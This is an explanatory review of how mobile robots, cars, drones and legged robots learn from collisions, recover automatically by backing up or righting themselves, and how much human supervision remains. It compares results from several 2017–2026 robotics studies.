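Simply adding the failures to the training data produced the most collisions. The algorithm trains its policy to copy recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(βA), where β is a positive constant and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than what the robot could expect in that situation. A bad action has a negative advantage and so a small weight, but the weight is never zero, so the policy still copies the action a little. In the version that did best, Wang and colleagues used the failures only to estimate how good or bad each situation was. The policy then learned which situations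 to avoid without copying the actions that led to a crash.

The gain over using successes alone was 1.4 percentage points, smaller than the variation between repeated trials. The researchers also ran the policies on two real robots, one wheeled and one four-legged. The policy that did best in simulation finished the test courses, while the others collided or got stuck.

Lee, Heo and colleagues (*RVN-Bench*, 2026) found a somewhat larger benefit in simulated homes and offices. They started with a network trained on collision-free trips and replaced 6.25 percent of those trips with ones that ended in a crash. A second network learned from the crashes to predict bad paths, and the software compared each proposed path with these predictions before choosing one. Collisions in unfamiliar buildings fell from 31.0 to 25.8 per kilometer, while the share of runs that reached the first goal hardly changed.

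Policies trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator did much better, with 3.6 to 15.5 collisions per kilometer. They learned by trial and error from their own mistakes rather than from crashes that someone else had arranged. But they also differed in their networks and amount of practice, and the best one had estimated distances as an extra input, so learning from their own crashes can't explain all of the improvement.

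### Reproducing a trained robot's crashes

*DevGRU* (Han, Kim and Kim, 2026) combines several of these ideas on a real wheeled robot, which follows a route through a building using a depth camera that measures the distance to each point in view. The route is a chain of places that the robot recorded while a person drove it. The robot estimates its position from the turning of its wheels, and small errors add up until the next place on the route appears to lie beside or inside a wall, so the robot drives toward the wall.

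Han and colleagues first trained the robot on about 10,000 samples of collision-free driving. They then sent it back through the same buildings and let it crash, while a person recorded each collision. For each crash, software used the recorded route to find the actual location of the next place and plan a safe path to it. This produced about 10,000 more samples, possibly from fewer crashes, since one approach to a wall can yield several samples.

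The retraining data therefore pairs the robot's observations before a crash with the path it should have taken. This avoids the problem Wang and colleagues found, because the data contains no bad actions to copy. It also focuses on mistakes the trained robot makes, as the drone's second round of flights did in 2017.

Han and colleagues tested three versions on two routes to find out how much the crashes helped. They scored a failed run as 0 and a successful run as the length of the shortest path divided by the distance the robot drove, so a perfect score is 1.

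| Version | Score | Share of route places reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision-free data only | 0.25 | 82% |
| With collision data | 0.49 | 73% |
| With collision data and correction of later places on the route | 0.73 | 99% |

The collision data nearly doubled the score, but the robot reached fewer places along the route. Han and colleagues explain that it could now avoid the obstacle right in front of it but kept aiming for misplaced goals and eventually hit something. The full system fixed this by shifting the rest of the route whenever a collision seemed likely. Adding the collision samples also doubled the amount of training data, so a version with 10,000 more collision-free samples would be needed to tell how much of the gain came from the crashes.

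In simulation, a robot can repeat the moments before a crash many times. *SEA-Nav* (2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot and, after a collision, often returns it to where it was about two seconds earlier to try again to avoid the obstacle.

### What the robot can't label

Robots can label their own failures only in a narrow sense. An accelerometer can mark the moment of impact, and software can then label the data leading up to it without human help. But the sensor doesn't show which earlier action caused the crash or what the robot should have done instead.

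The drone's designers handled labeling with a simple rule about the first and last images of each flight. The hallway car's network learned from many examples which steering sequences led to collisions. DevGRU needed more precise labels, which came from a person who recorded the collisions and from a route that a person had driven beforehand. Han and colleagues therefore call their method semi-automatic. Labeling crashes takes almost no human work when the network only has to recognize danger, but it takes more when the network has to learn the right response.

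### When a crash is cheap

The drone could crash 11,500 times because it was light and slow and had a cheap protective hull. It could also fly back to its starting point by itself after most collisions. Ackerman notes that people still had to change the batteries and sometimes the hull. A battery lasted about five minutes, so 40 hours of flying would have taken roughly 480 full charges.

BADGR explicitly assumes that collisions during training are acceptable, and describes this as realistic for many mobile robots. The assumption was reasonable for the robot it used, which was fairly light and backed away from urban obstacles when it got close.

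The assumption that a robot can survive repeated crashes fails for heavy or fast vehicles. A 1,500-kilogram car at 10 meters per second has 75,000 joules of kinetic energy, almost 9,000 times as much as BADGR's robot at 1 meter per second. A few such crashes could destroy the car, so nobody could collect thousands of them as training data.

The crashes can instead happen in a simulator. *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (2022) describes a flying robot with a neural network trained to predict collisions from about 1.5 million simulated data points. Its predictions were 98 percent accurate on held-out simulated data.

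A robot can crash far more often in a real building than in simulation, however. Lee and colleagues trained a network on 828 hours of simulated collision-free driving. It had 31.0 collisions per kilometer in simulated test buildings and 196.4, more than six times as many, when it controlled a real robot, though the real test had only 20 runs. A network trained on 54 hours of real driving did even worse, at 223.5, so the simulated data was still useful.

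The assumption also fails around people, whatever the robot weighs, because researchers can't let it hit pedestrians to collect examples. Kahn and colleagues warn that people and cars react to the robot, which could bias the data it records. If pedestrians always step aside, driving straight at a person will look safe in the recordings.

Near misses are the obvious substitute for crashes. For *Forecasting Time-to-Collision from Monocular Video* (2019), researchers recorded people in indoor hallways from a suitcase fitted with cameras and a laser scanner. Software found the people in the images, and the other sensors measured how far away they were. The dataset has 13,685 near-collision sequences, which is more than the number of drone crashes.

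## Automatic recovery: backing up and carrying on

Crashes are useful as training data only if the robot can keep driving after them. Unlike a simulator's reset, a recovery routine on a real robot can move the robot only with its own motors. After recovering, the robot usually starts its next attempt close to the obstacle it hit.

Automatic recovery, which Stachowicz and colleagues call a "pseudo-reset", affects what the robot learns. A simulator can spread the starting points evenly over a course, but a robot that recovers on the spot gathers a lot of data near the obstacles it keeps hitting and may take a long time to reach the rest of the course. If it can't get free, all its new data come from the same place, and Stachowicz and colleagues warn that learning can then break down.

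### The basic routine

Most recovery routines for wheeled robots follow the same steps. When software detects that the robot has hit something or stopped making progress, it takes over from the policy. The robot stops, reverses a short distance and turns, and then the policy resumes. In BADGR, Kahn and colleagues needed only one extra check in the data-collection loop. After each random command, the software looks for a collision, and if it finds one, the robot backs up and rotates. BADGR's robot can turn on the spot by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds, so it doesn't have to turn while reversing, as a car with steered front wheels does.

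The Berkeley hallway car also backs up automatically. In the simulated version of that experiment, Kahn and colleagues did not use the simulator's resets because they wanted to imitate continuous learning in the real world. After a crash, the simulated car performed a fixed backup maneuver and started its next episode from wherever it ended up.

*Rapid Exploration for Open-World Navigation with Latent Goal Models* (Shah, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) describes RECON, a navigation system that uses the same model of robot as BADGR. Its dataset contains more than 5,000 drives in nine outdoor environments, recorded over 18 months and partly taken from BADGR. After a collision, the robot backs out and begins a new recording. The software also uses the collision labels to split the random driving into separate drives that each end in a collision. This is useful because RECON's network learns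 how many steps separate two camera images, and a crash and reversal in the middle of a drive would make nearby places look far apart.

Shah and colleagues say the maneuver frees the robot "whenever possible". Their recordings include robots that got stuck in mud or pits, or flipped over on bumpy ground.

Honda and colleagues use a more elaborate recovery controller. It simulates many possible command sequences with a simple mathematical model of the car and favors those with higher predicted rewards. The model would be inaccurate at racing speed, but it works here because a car backing away from a wall moves slowly. Because the predicted reward includes the collision penalty, the controller can also avoid reversing into an obstacle that the laser scanner has detected. The policy gets control back only after the car has stayed clear of collisions for a set number of steps. Otherwise, control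 could switch rapidly back and forth while the car was still against the wall.

### How many crashes the routine handles

The hallway car's test results give a rough idea of how much work automatic recovery saves. The car crashed about every 3 seconds under random driving and every 44 seconds under the trained policy, or about 1,270 and 82 times per hour of driving. If a person needed 20 seconds to walk to the car and turn it around, one hour of random driving would require about seven hours of manual resets, and one hour with the trained policy would require 27 minutes.

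The car trained on four hours of data. If its crash rate stayed between these two values, it crashed between 330 and 5,100 times. It flipped about every half hour, so people had to set it upright about eight times. Even with only 330 crashes, the routine handled roughly 40 for each one that needed a person.

### How FastRLAP practices

FastRLAP goes further than these systems by having its small car learn to drive fast as well as avoid obstacles. Practice is run by a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few modes and switches between them when set conditions are met. In driving mode, it gives the policy the direction and distance of the next checkpoint on the course. The indoor courses have three or four checkpoints each. A checkpoint can be up to 40 meters away and is usually out of sight. When the car reaches one, the program selects the next, so the car keeps circling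 the course.

If the car collides or gets stuck, the program picks a random steering angle, reverses the car a short distance and returns control to the policy. The random angle makes the car likely to start its next attempt from a slightly different position and direction. If it always reversed in a straight line, it would return to the path that led to the crash and could easily crash the same way again. Other researchers have trained a second policy for recovery, but Stachowicz and colleagues found that this simple script was enough.

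The policy can only drive forward, which leaves it less to learn but means it can't free a car whose nose is against a wall. Without the recovery script, the real car's training could have ended the first time it drove into a wall.

The reward for each step is

r = v · g/|g| − C₁ (if stuck) − C₂|a| (if |a| > A)

where v is the car's velocity, g points from the car to the next checkpoint, a is the lateral acceleration, A is the collision threshold, and C₁ and C₂ set the size of the penalties. The first term is the car's speed in the direction of the checkpoint. A car moving at 3 meters per second straight toward the checkpoint gets 3, while one moving at an angle of 60 degrees to that direction gets 1.5. The formula ignores walls, so if there is one between the car and the checkpoint, the car earns reward for driving at it until it hits.

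The penalty for getting stuck is 10. The policy acts ten times a second, so a car driving toward the checkpoint at the indoor limit of 3.5 meters per second earns a reward of 35 per second. It would earn about 105 in the three seconds the software takes to detect that a car is stuck. Getting stuck therefore reduces the reward mainly through lost driving time, and training would strongly discourage it even without a penalty.

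Before the car began practicing, Stachowicz and colleagues trained a neural network on the RECON dataset to extract useful features from camera images. (They say that a person drove the robot to collect this dataset, whereas Shah and colleagues say that the robot drove itself at random.) They then froze this network, so only much smaller networks had to learn during practice, and a workstation could update them about 800 times a second.

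A person also drives one slow lap of each course, usually in less than a minute. The system takes its checkpoints from this lap. Half of the data in every training update comes from the slow lap and half from the car's own practice.

Speed limits kept the crashes mild. Stachowicz and colleagues tried fixed limits and one that rose steadily during training, from 2.5 to 6.75 meters per second. On one outdoor course, the rising limit reduced the best lap time from 17.1 to 13.1 seconds, although the median of the last five laps was slightly slower. They report that the car learned the basics at low speed and that the gradual increase did not cause high-speed crashes. The car has about seven times as much kinetic energy at the final limit as at the first, so crashes were gentlest early in training, when mistakes are most common.

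### FastRLAP's lap times and collisions

Stachowicz and colleagues tested the system on five real courses. The human expert in the table drove while watching the car from outside.

| Course | First lap | First lap without a collision | Slow human lap | Best lap | Human expert | Median collisions in last five laps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor A, carpeted, 70 m | 1.9 min | 4.1 min | 54 s | 32.7 s | 25 s | 0 |
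| Indoor B, slippery tiles, 120 m | 3.7 min | 12.4 min | 70 s | 44.2 s | 43 s | 3 |
| Indoor C, small with tight turns | 2.0 min | 7.3 min | 17 s | 10.9 s | 7 s | 0 |
| Outdoor D, patches of tall grass, 60 m | 3.3 min | 11.0 min | 43 s | 17.1 s | 18 s | 0 |
| Outdoor E, among trees, 120 m | 4.7 min | 19.3 min | 160 s | 62.1 s | 40 s | 3 |

The car took two to four times as long to complete its first collision-free lap as to complete its first lap. Every earlier lap included at least one collision, so until then the car depended on automatic recovery to keep going.

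The car's lap times were within 5 percent of the expert's, as the paper describes them, on only two of the five courses. On the other three, its best lap was 31 to 56 percent slower. The comparison is fairer on Indoor C, where a person also drove using the view from the car. That person's best lap took 11.1 seconds, with a median of two collisions per lap. The car was slightly faster on its own and had fewer collisions.

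The median collision counts make the finished policies look safer than they were. On Indoor A, the last five laps had a median of zero collisions but a mean of two, so the car collided ten times, all in one or two of those laps. Over all of training, the car averaged 2.5 collisions per lap on Indoor A, 7.5 on Indoor B and 2.7 on Indoor C.

Stachowicz and colleagues measured the value of automatic recovery by removing it on a simulated dirt track:

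| Simulated dirt track | With automatic recovery | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First lap | 173 s | 405 s |
| Best lap | 18.0 s | 21.7 s |
| Total collisions | 48 | 156 |

The robot without recovery spent long periods stuck, even though it had the slow lap to learn from. Recovery probably matters more for the real car than it did in this test, because the simulated robot could reverse and turn on the spot. Its policy could learn to free itself, which the real car's forward-only policy can't do. The paper also lists only one run for each version, so luck may explain part of the difference.

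On the real Indoor C course, the researchers kept automatic recovery and removed or replaced other parts of the system:

| Version | First lap | Best lap | Total collisions | Collisions per lap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system | 117 s | 10.9 s | 126 | 2.7 |
| No slow human lap in the training data | 239 s | 16.0 s | 206 | 22.9 |
| No pre-training | 233 s | 12.7 s | 174 | 9.7 |
| Pre-training on ordinary photographs | 50 s | 19.7 s | 168 | 6.5 |
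| Position estimates instead of camera images | 274 s | 12.7 s | 190 | 12.7 |

The slow lap made the biggest difference to safety. Without it, the car had a median of 12 collisions per lap, compared with zero for the complete system. The figures also imply that the car without the slow lap completed only nine laps, compared with 46 for the complete system. A minute or less of careful human driving prevented many crashes, probably because it gave the algorithm examples of getting around the course before the policy could do so by itself.

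The other versions show why good vision reduces crashes. A car given only its position has to hit each obstacle to learn where that obstacle is, while a car with a camera can recognize obstacles that resemble ones it has already hit. The car pre-trained on ordinary photographs had the fastest first lap, but its best lap was slower than the human's slow lap. Stachowicz and colleagues suggest that fast driving requires features such as depth, which a network trained to classify photographs does not learn well.

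A policy trained only on existing recordings, including 15 minutes of expert driving, never completed a lap of this course.

### Recovery among pedestrians

Recovery requires more care when people are nearby. In *SACSoN*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023) sent robots built on Roomba vacuum cleaner bases through five office environments to learn how people move around them. The robots covered 58.7 kilometers in about 75 hours, an average of about 0.2 meters per second. For half of the dataset, the policy steered them toward pedestrians to record more encounters.

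Each robot has a bumper with a contact sensor on the left and another on the right. When one of them registers a collision, the robot backs up about half a meter and turns about 45 degrees away from that side. FastRLAP's random steering does not depend on the side of the collision.

The maneuver resolved 70 percent of what Hirose and colleagues call simple collisions, in which the robot ran into something difficult to see, such as glass or an object lower than its camera. The remaining cases included robots that were boxed in by several obstacles and collided again each time they tried to leave, and robots whose wheels were stuck on an air vent.

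For these cases, the robot sends a message to a remote operator, who drives it free through a web page. The operator can do other work between requests, and the method works as long as the wheels can still move the robot.

Hirose and colleagues retrained the driving policy on the new data at the end of each day. Over five days, calls for help fell by 95.5 percent to 0.18 per ten minutes, or about one every 55 minutes. This implies about four per ten minutes on the first day. Retraining changed the driving policy, so the improvement probably came from the robot getting into trouble less often rather than from a better escape maneuver.

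The researchers later compared finished policies in 15 real-world runs each, with people walking around the robot. The robot bumped into pedestrians 20 times with an older navigation method and once with their new one. The robot was slow, but contact with people was a real possibility in this kind of work. Backing away is a sensible response to touching someone's leg, but it moves the robot toward anyone standing behind it.

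### What the algorithm should record after a crash

Once a robot can drive on after a crash, its designers have to decide what the crash means for learning. An off-policy algorithm stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, along with a flag d that is 1 if the task ended there and 0 otherwise. It then trains its value estimate for that state and action toward the target

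y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount for delay, and V(s′) is the estimated future reward from the next state. When d is 1, the future counts for nothing. This fits a simulator that ends the episode after every crash, but it's less obviously right for a robot that will be driving again two seconds later.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, studied this choice for simulated wheeled robots that drive to a goal. Each episode allows K collisions. The Kth collision resets the simulation, as does reaching the goal or running out of time. After each earlier collision, the robot stays where it is and keeps the same goal and obstacles. There is no recovery routine, so the policy has to steer away from the obstacle. The usual practice is K = 1.

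Two rules govern what the software stores:

- Every collision gets the flag d = 1, even if the robot drives on. The target is then just the collision penalty of −10, and a later success can't make up for it.
- If the robot gets away from the obstacle on the next step, the software discards that step, which the paper calls a bridge transition. If the robot collides again instead, the software keeps the step as another failure.

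The bridge transition is discarded because it starts with the robot in contact with an obstacle. If the algorithm learned from it, it would treat that contact as an ordinary point on the way to the goal. In tests of the finished policy, however, any collision ends the run.

Small budgets sped up learning and raised the final success rate. With K = 2, the robot reached success rates of 50, 70 and 80 percent in at least 36.7 percent fewer training steps than with K = 1. At the end of training, it succeeded in 96 percent of runs in the training environment and 80 percent in an unfamiliar one, compared with 93 and 74 percent for K = 1. These are averages over ten repetitions of the training. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to extra practice in difficult spots, which the usual reset cuts short.

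Large budgets hurt performance, and with K = 50 the success rate stayed below that of the usual method throughout training. A robot stuck against an obstacle can fill its training data with dozens of almost identical crashes. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a filter that stores a collision only if the robot's heading has changed by some minimum angle since the previous one. With a minimum of three degrees and K = 50, the filter discarded 94 percent of collisions. It made the choice of K matter much less but didn't raise the best success rate by much.

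All of this training took place in simulation, where collisions do no damage. On a real robot, a second collision per episode would add wear and a further chance of damage, but a person would have to move the robot less often. The experiments can't show which effect is larger. Wang and colleagues also ran the trained policies on two wheeled robots and a legged one, and the K = 2 policy completed courses on which the K = 1 policy crashed or got stuck. These trials tested the policies only after training, and the paper presents them as qualitative evidence.

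Honda and colleagues object to the first rule. Setting d = 1 after a crash treats all later driving as worthless, although their real car soon drives on. They compare three possible targets:

crash ends the task: y = r

recovery takes no time: y = r + γV(s′)

recovery time counts: y = r + γᴸV(s′)

In the third, s′ is the state after recovery and L is the number of recovery steps plus one, so later driving counts less after a longer recovery. The car gets no reward during recovery, because reversing would otherwise count as negative speed and penalize the policy for the recovery controller's actions.

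A worked example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the car normally drives at 2 meters per second and earns 0.2 per step. With a discount of 0.99, its future reward is 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20. If a crash at that speed gives a reward of −2, the targets are

| How the algorithm treats the crash | Recovery in 1 second | Recovery in 3 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash ends the task | −2 | −2 |
| Recovery takes no time | 17.8 | 17.8 |
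| Recovery time counts | 14.2 | 8.8 |

Treating the crash as the end of the episode lowers the target by a further 16.2 or 10.8 points compared with counting the recovery time. Honda and colleagues call this difference the hidden collision penalty. In the example, it is several times the penalty the designers chose, and it is larger when the car recovers faster, although a quick recovery should make a crash less serious. Ignoring recovery time, by contrast, penalizes a crash too little.

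Counting the recovery time produced faster driving than the conventional targets, both in simulation and on the real car. Honda and colleagues argue that accurate values matter most near the walls because the fastest line runs there.

The best target depends partly on what the designers want from the finished robot. If the first collision ends its job, a target that counts no future reward after a crash fits that job, and the extra penalty encourages caution. For a robot that practices continuously, the third target is more accurate. But it also penalizes crashes less, so designers who want careful driving may have to raise the explicit penalty. They can see and adjust that penalty, whereas the hidden one changes with the car's skill and recovery time.

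### When backing up doesn't work

The most obvious danger of reversing is hitting something behind the robot. FastRLAP's driving camera faces forward, and its recovery script sets a steering angle without checking what is behind the car. On a course bounded by walls, the likely result is another bump, but near a staircase or a small child it could be much worse. A planner like the one Honda and colleagues use reduces this risk, but only for obstacles that its sensor can detect. Reversing slowly also helps because a slower collision does less damage.

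FastRLAP's software can detect that the car is still stuck after a recovery attempt and try another random angle. If each attempt had an independent 70 percent chance of success, the car would still be stuck after three attempts only about 3 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a robot boxed in by furniture or with its wheels caught on a vent tends to fail for the same reason each time. Repeating the script in those cases adds wear without helping much.

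Backing up may not work on soft ground, because reversing requires grip. In one of FastRLAP's simulated courses, a large pool of mud could trap the robot permanently. The complete system learned to use a narrow bridge instead, but every other version Stachowicz and colleagues tried failed on this course.

Recovery also depends on detecting collisions correctly. If a hard turn triggers a false alarm, the car may back up even though it was driving well, and the collision penalty teaches the policy to avoid a safe turn. After a missed crash, the policy may keep pushing the robot against the obstacle until the software classifies the robot as stuck.

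Automatic recovery can also let damage build up unnoticed. A person who resets a robot by hand sees a cracked panel or loose wheel, but a script can send the robot back toward the same glass door hundreds of times without anyone checking for damage. Kahn and colleagues kept some human oversight of BADGR by mounting a phone on the robot so they could watch live video and drive the robot remotely if necessary.

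## Flips and other states a robot cannot leave unaided

A recovery script that backs the car up works only while the wheels can push against the ground. If the car flips onto its roof, data collection stops until somebody turns it over. The flipped car is in an irrecoverable state, meaning one that a robot can't leave with its own actuators and controllers.

Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on the robot's body and all the controllers available to it, so any such claim has to specify both. Stachowicz and colleagues call FastRLAP's collisions and stuck states irrecoverable. The policy can only drive forward, so it cannot leave these states by itself, but the car can free itself with the recovery script.

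### Four test cases

A small car lying on its roof has its wheels in the air, so motor and steering commands produce almost no force against the ground. Better software is therefore unlikely to help the car right itself.

A rover wedged in thick grass, as happened in BADGR's off-road tests, is harder to classify because its wheels still touch the ground and some sequence of reversing and turning might free it. If a person can drive it out by remote control, the robot was physically able to escape, but its software couldn't find the way. If the person fails too, a working sequence may still exist, so someone has to decide how many failed attempts are enough to call the state irrecoverable.

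An ordinary drone on its back is stuck because its propellers produce thrust in only one direction, which now presses it into the floor. A drone whose motors can run backward can take off from the same position.

A robot with a flat battery can't recover by itself because its controller can't run, whatever the controller's design. If the robot has a charging dock, it can avoid this state by returning to the dock while it has enough charge. Once it has too little charge for the trip, it can't reach the dock unaided, even though it may drive normally for several more minutes.

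Whether a robot can get up also depends on its surroundings. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to get up after falling under a table or other obstacle. It succeeded in 95 of 150 real attempts across seven scenes. At that rate, recovery is likely but not certain, so a robot that falls often will eventually need help.

### How often robots flip

The Berkeley hallway car provides the clearest figure for a real robot. It needed a person only when it flipped, about every 30 minutes or 2.2 kilometers. Kahn and colleagues don't say what tipped the car over or whether flips became rarer as the policy improved. The estimate is rough because it is based on only about eight flips, a count consistent with a true average interval of anywhere from about 15 to 70 minutes.

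BADGR's paper does not report how many times the robot flipped in its 42 hours of data collection. It says only that the robot "periodically" needed a person, for example after a flip, and that this could be a significant burden at a remote site. The hallway car's flip rate can't provide a useful estimate for BADGR because the two robots differ too much in size and terrain.

The later racing studies add little about flips. FastRLAP's training needed no human intervention, which suggests that the car never ended up on its roof, but the paper doesn't mention flips. Stachowicz and Levine's method tries to prevent rollovers, but their real-car results combine rollovers with crashes. They count rollovers separately only in simulation, where all 287 failures of the standard algorithm SAC on flat ground were rollovers. The flat course was an endless plane, so the car's driving must have caused them.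 On bumpy ground, SAC had 363 rollovers.

### Changing the controller or the body

A better controller can make more states recoverable without hardware changes. The manufacturer's routine for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, gets it up only when it is lying face up on a flat surface. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a controller, trained in simulation, that got the same robot up from its back and its front on six kinds of terrain. Such recoveries used to be rare. The paper notes that at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, 26 of 46 trials included a fall, and people had to help after 25 of those falls.

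Changing the robot's body can matter just as much. *REFLEX* (Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Liu and Karydis flew drones into a wall at 3.5 meters per second. A drone with a flexible frame recovered in every trial and one with a rigid frame in none, although both used the same controller and recovery strategy. Another team's drone, built inside a shell of rods and cables, survived a wall impact at 7.8 meters per second, landed, turned itself upright and took off again.

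Some robots do not need righting after a flip. A wheeled robot whose wheels are taller than its chassis can drive with either side up, although a camera or laser scanner mounted on top would get in the way. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) notes that some legged robots are also designed so that recovery is trivial or unnecessary, but that such designs may not be possible for larger and more complex machines.

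### Getting a fallen drone back into the air

In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a quadrotor reversible motors and trained a policy to take it from any resting position on the ground to a stable hover directly above. If the drone is upside down, it uses reverse thrust to leave the ground, turns over in the air and steadies itself.

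The drone's sensors make this difficult. A small camera measures how fast the ground moves across its view, and an infrared sensor measures the distance to the ground. Both point downward in normal flight, so they face the sky when the drone is on its back. The camera's measurements can also fail during fast movement. Software that estimates position and velocity from such readings may break down, so the policy uses the readings directly, with invalid ones flagged, along with acceleration and rotation data. The policy is a recurrent network, so it carries information forward from earlier readings.

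The policy sets a total thrust and three rotation rates fifty times a second. A conventional controller converts these into motor speeds. It compares the drone's measured angular acceleration with the desired one and adjusts the motors, which helps counter wind or an uneven load. It also reverses all four motors together, because frequent individual reversals could overheat them.

Zhao and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation, with 2,048 drones in parallel, in about 30 minutes on a desktop computer. They rewarded the drone for being upright and close to its hover point, and penalized ground contact, thrust reversals and abrupt commands. During training, a second network, the critic, estimated future rewards using the drone's true position and velocity. The finished policy succeeded in 95 percent of simulated trials, compared with 7 percent when the critic had only the sensor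 readings.

The researchers then ran ten real indoor trials in each of three conditions, without further training. They also tried a simpler motor controller that lacked the correction for disturbances:

| Condition | Recoveries, full system | Recoveries, simpler controller | Average largest sideways drift, full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disturbance | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.53 m |
| Wind | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.84 m |
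| Extra weight | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.86 m |

The drift figures cover successful trials only. In the undisturbed trials, a successful recovery took 1.3 seconds on average.

In half of the trials in each condition, the drone started upright and didn't have to turn over. The paper doesn't split the results by starting position. If both failures in wind came from upside-down starts, the success rate for those starts was only three in five. Ten successes in a row are also weaker evidence than they look, since a system that works 80 percent of the time would succeed in all ten trials about one time in nine.

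The drift could be a problem after a collision, because a drone that has just hit a wall is probably lying near it. Zhao and colleagues blame the drift mainly on the downward camera, which becomes unreliable in poor light or over surfaces with little texture. They don't explain what went wrong in the four failed trials of the full system. Outdoors, the drone recovered on several surfaces, including a slope, which it had not practiced on in simulation, but the paper gives no success rate for these tests.

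### Recovering before the drone hits the ground

REFLEX is designed to keep the drone from falling. Hermeler and colleagues used a 371-gram quadrotor with a soft, ring-shaped frame. The frame protected the drone in frontal impacts at 5 meters per second, but the standard autopilot still lost control almost every time.

The autopilot failed because of a safeguard in its software. The software estimates velocity by combining data from the drone's motion sensors with outside measurements, which came from a motion-capture system in these tests. The safeguard rejects any measurement that differs too much from the software's prediction, since such a reading is usually an error. A wall impact reverses the drone's velocity within tens of milliseconds, so the software rejected correct measurements. In one trial, the drone was flying backward at more than 4 meters per second while its estimated velocity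 stayed near zero. Loosening the safeguard would have let measurement errors through in normal flight.

REFLEX works in three steps:

1. A small recurrent network takes control and levels the drone. It uses only acceleration, rotation rates and the direction of gravity, which stay fairly reliable after an impact.
2. After 0.3 seconds, the software resets the position and velocity estimates to match the outside measurements.
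3. The autopilot gets control back once the drone is nearly level, is rotating slowly and has a velocity estimate that agrees with the measurements. These conditions must hold for a tenth of a second.

The network has 6,916 parameters and runs on the drone's flight controller. To train it in simulation, the researchers first flew the drone into a wall 47 times and recorded its position, tilt and motion shortly after each impact. They started 70 percent of the simulated episodes from the resulting 1,306 states and the rest from more extreme invented ones. The crash data here supplied starting states rather than labels, so the simulator never had to model the collision itself, which would be difficult with a soft frame.

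In the real tests, a recovery counted only if the drone reached a set point away from the wall within ten seconds and held its position there for one second.

| Impact speed | With REFLEX | Standard autopilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 5 m/s | 19 of 22 | 1 of 14 |
| About 3 m/s | 9 of 11 | 10 of 15 |

The difference at 5 meters per second is too large to attribute to chance, but the one at 3 meters per second could easily be chance. The last 15 trials at 5 meters per second all succeeded, in a single flight with an impact about every 21 seconds. The drone also recovered from two impacts at about 6 meters per second in a separate flight. At 5 meters per second, it typically moved up to 2.5 meters from the wall before settling, so it would need a fairly open room.

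All three failures at 5 meters per second happened after the autopilot took back control. In one, the velocity estimate was accurate at the handover but later pointed in the wrong direction, and the pilot intervened. In another, the autopilot switched to a second estimate with a similar error and flew the drone back toward the wall. In the third, the drone was climbing at 2.5 meters per second while the estimate showed a slight descent. Hermeler and colleagues conclude that the checks should continue after the handover and cover vertical motion separately.

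The experiments didn't include a conventional stabilizing controller with the same reset of the estimates, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the learned network. The setup also favored REFLEX, because every impact was nearly head-on against a flat wall and the motion-capture system both triggered REFLEX and supplied the measurements for the reset. The researchers kept the drone's forward tilt below 15 degrees because impacts at more than 20 degrees had flipped it over. REFLEX works only if the drone is still in the air with working motors, so it can't help one already lying on its back.

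### From recovery skill to learning run

Neither drone study used its recovery policy to keep a real learning run going. Both trained the policy in simulation and then tested it without further training. REFLEX came closest, with 15 recoveries in one flight. The drone repeatedly hit a wall, recovered and flew back for another approach, but it did not learn from the impacts.

A rough calculation estimates how often a person would have to pick up a drone that had both skills. It assumes one drone with both a soft frame and reversible motors, which neither team built. Gandhi and colleagues' 2017 drone hit something about every 12.5 seconds. If REFLEX failed after 3 of every 22 crashes, a drone that crashed this often would fall about every minute and a half. If it landed undamaged and a fall-recovery policy got it flying again eight times out of ten, a person would have to pick it up about every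 eight minutes. The 2017 drone's battery lasted only about five minutes, so people would have to change batteries more often than they picked up the drone.

In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk better on real grass, carpet and other surfaces. Whenever it fell, a separate policy rolled it over and stood it up for the next attempt. They had trained that policy in simulation by dropping the robot from about half a meter at random angles, and it worked on all the real test surfaces without further training.

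Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained another four-legged robot to walk forward and backward on flat ground in about an hour and a half. Each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than a walking attempt, so they also trained the robot to limit its tilt and fall less often. Two of the three training runs needed no human help. In the third, people stepped in twice because the robot was stuck in a corner of the training area.

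## Human intervention and how much supervision remains

When a robot can't recover by itself, a person has to help, as happened twice with the walking robot that got stuck in a corner. Papers often count these interventions but don't report most of the time people spend near the robot.

### Five kinds of human work

Physical rescue means going to the robot and handling it, for example to turn a flipped car back onto its wheels. In a remote rescue, an operator drives a stuck robot free over a network connection, as in the SACSoN offices. In a takeover, a person sees trouble ahead and steers the robot away before it crashes. Setting up a run includes placing the robot, swapping batteries and driving any demonstration lap. Standing watch means staying close enough to do any of the other jobs when needed.

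A stuck robot often comes to no further harm, so its rescue can usually wait, and one person can look after several robots. A person who takes over to prevent crashes has to watch all the time, because a car driving at 2 meters per second toward a wall 1 meter away hits it in half a second.

An intervention is an action that a person takes during training, so a paper can truthfully report "no human interventions" even if someone set up the run and watched the robot throughout. For example, FastRLAP's training needed no human intervention, but a person first drove a lap of each course.

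### Eight rescues in four hours

The Berkeley hallway car required far more supervision time than intervention time. It flipped about every 30 minutes, so it needed about eight rescues in four hours of training. If each rescue took a minute, they took about eight minutes in total. But nobody could predict the next flip, so someone had to stay within reach for all four hours to keep the car training.

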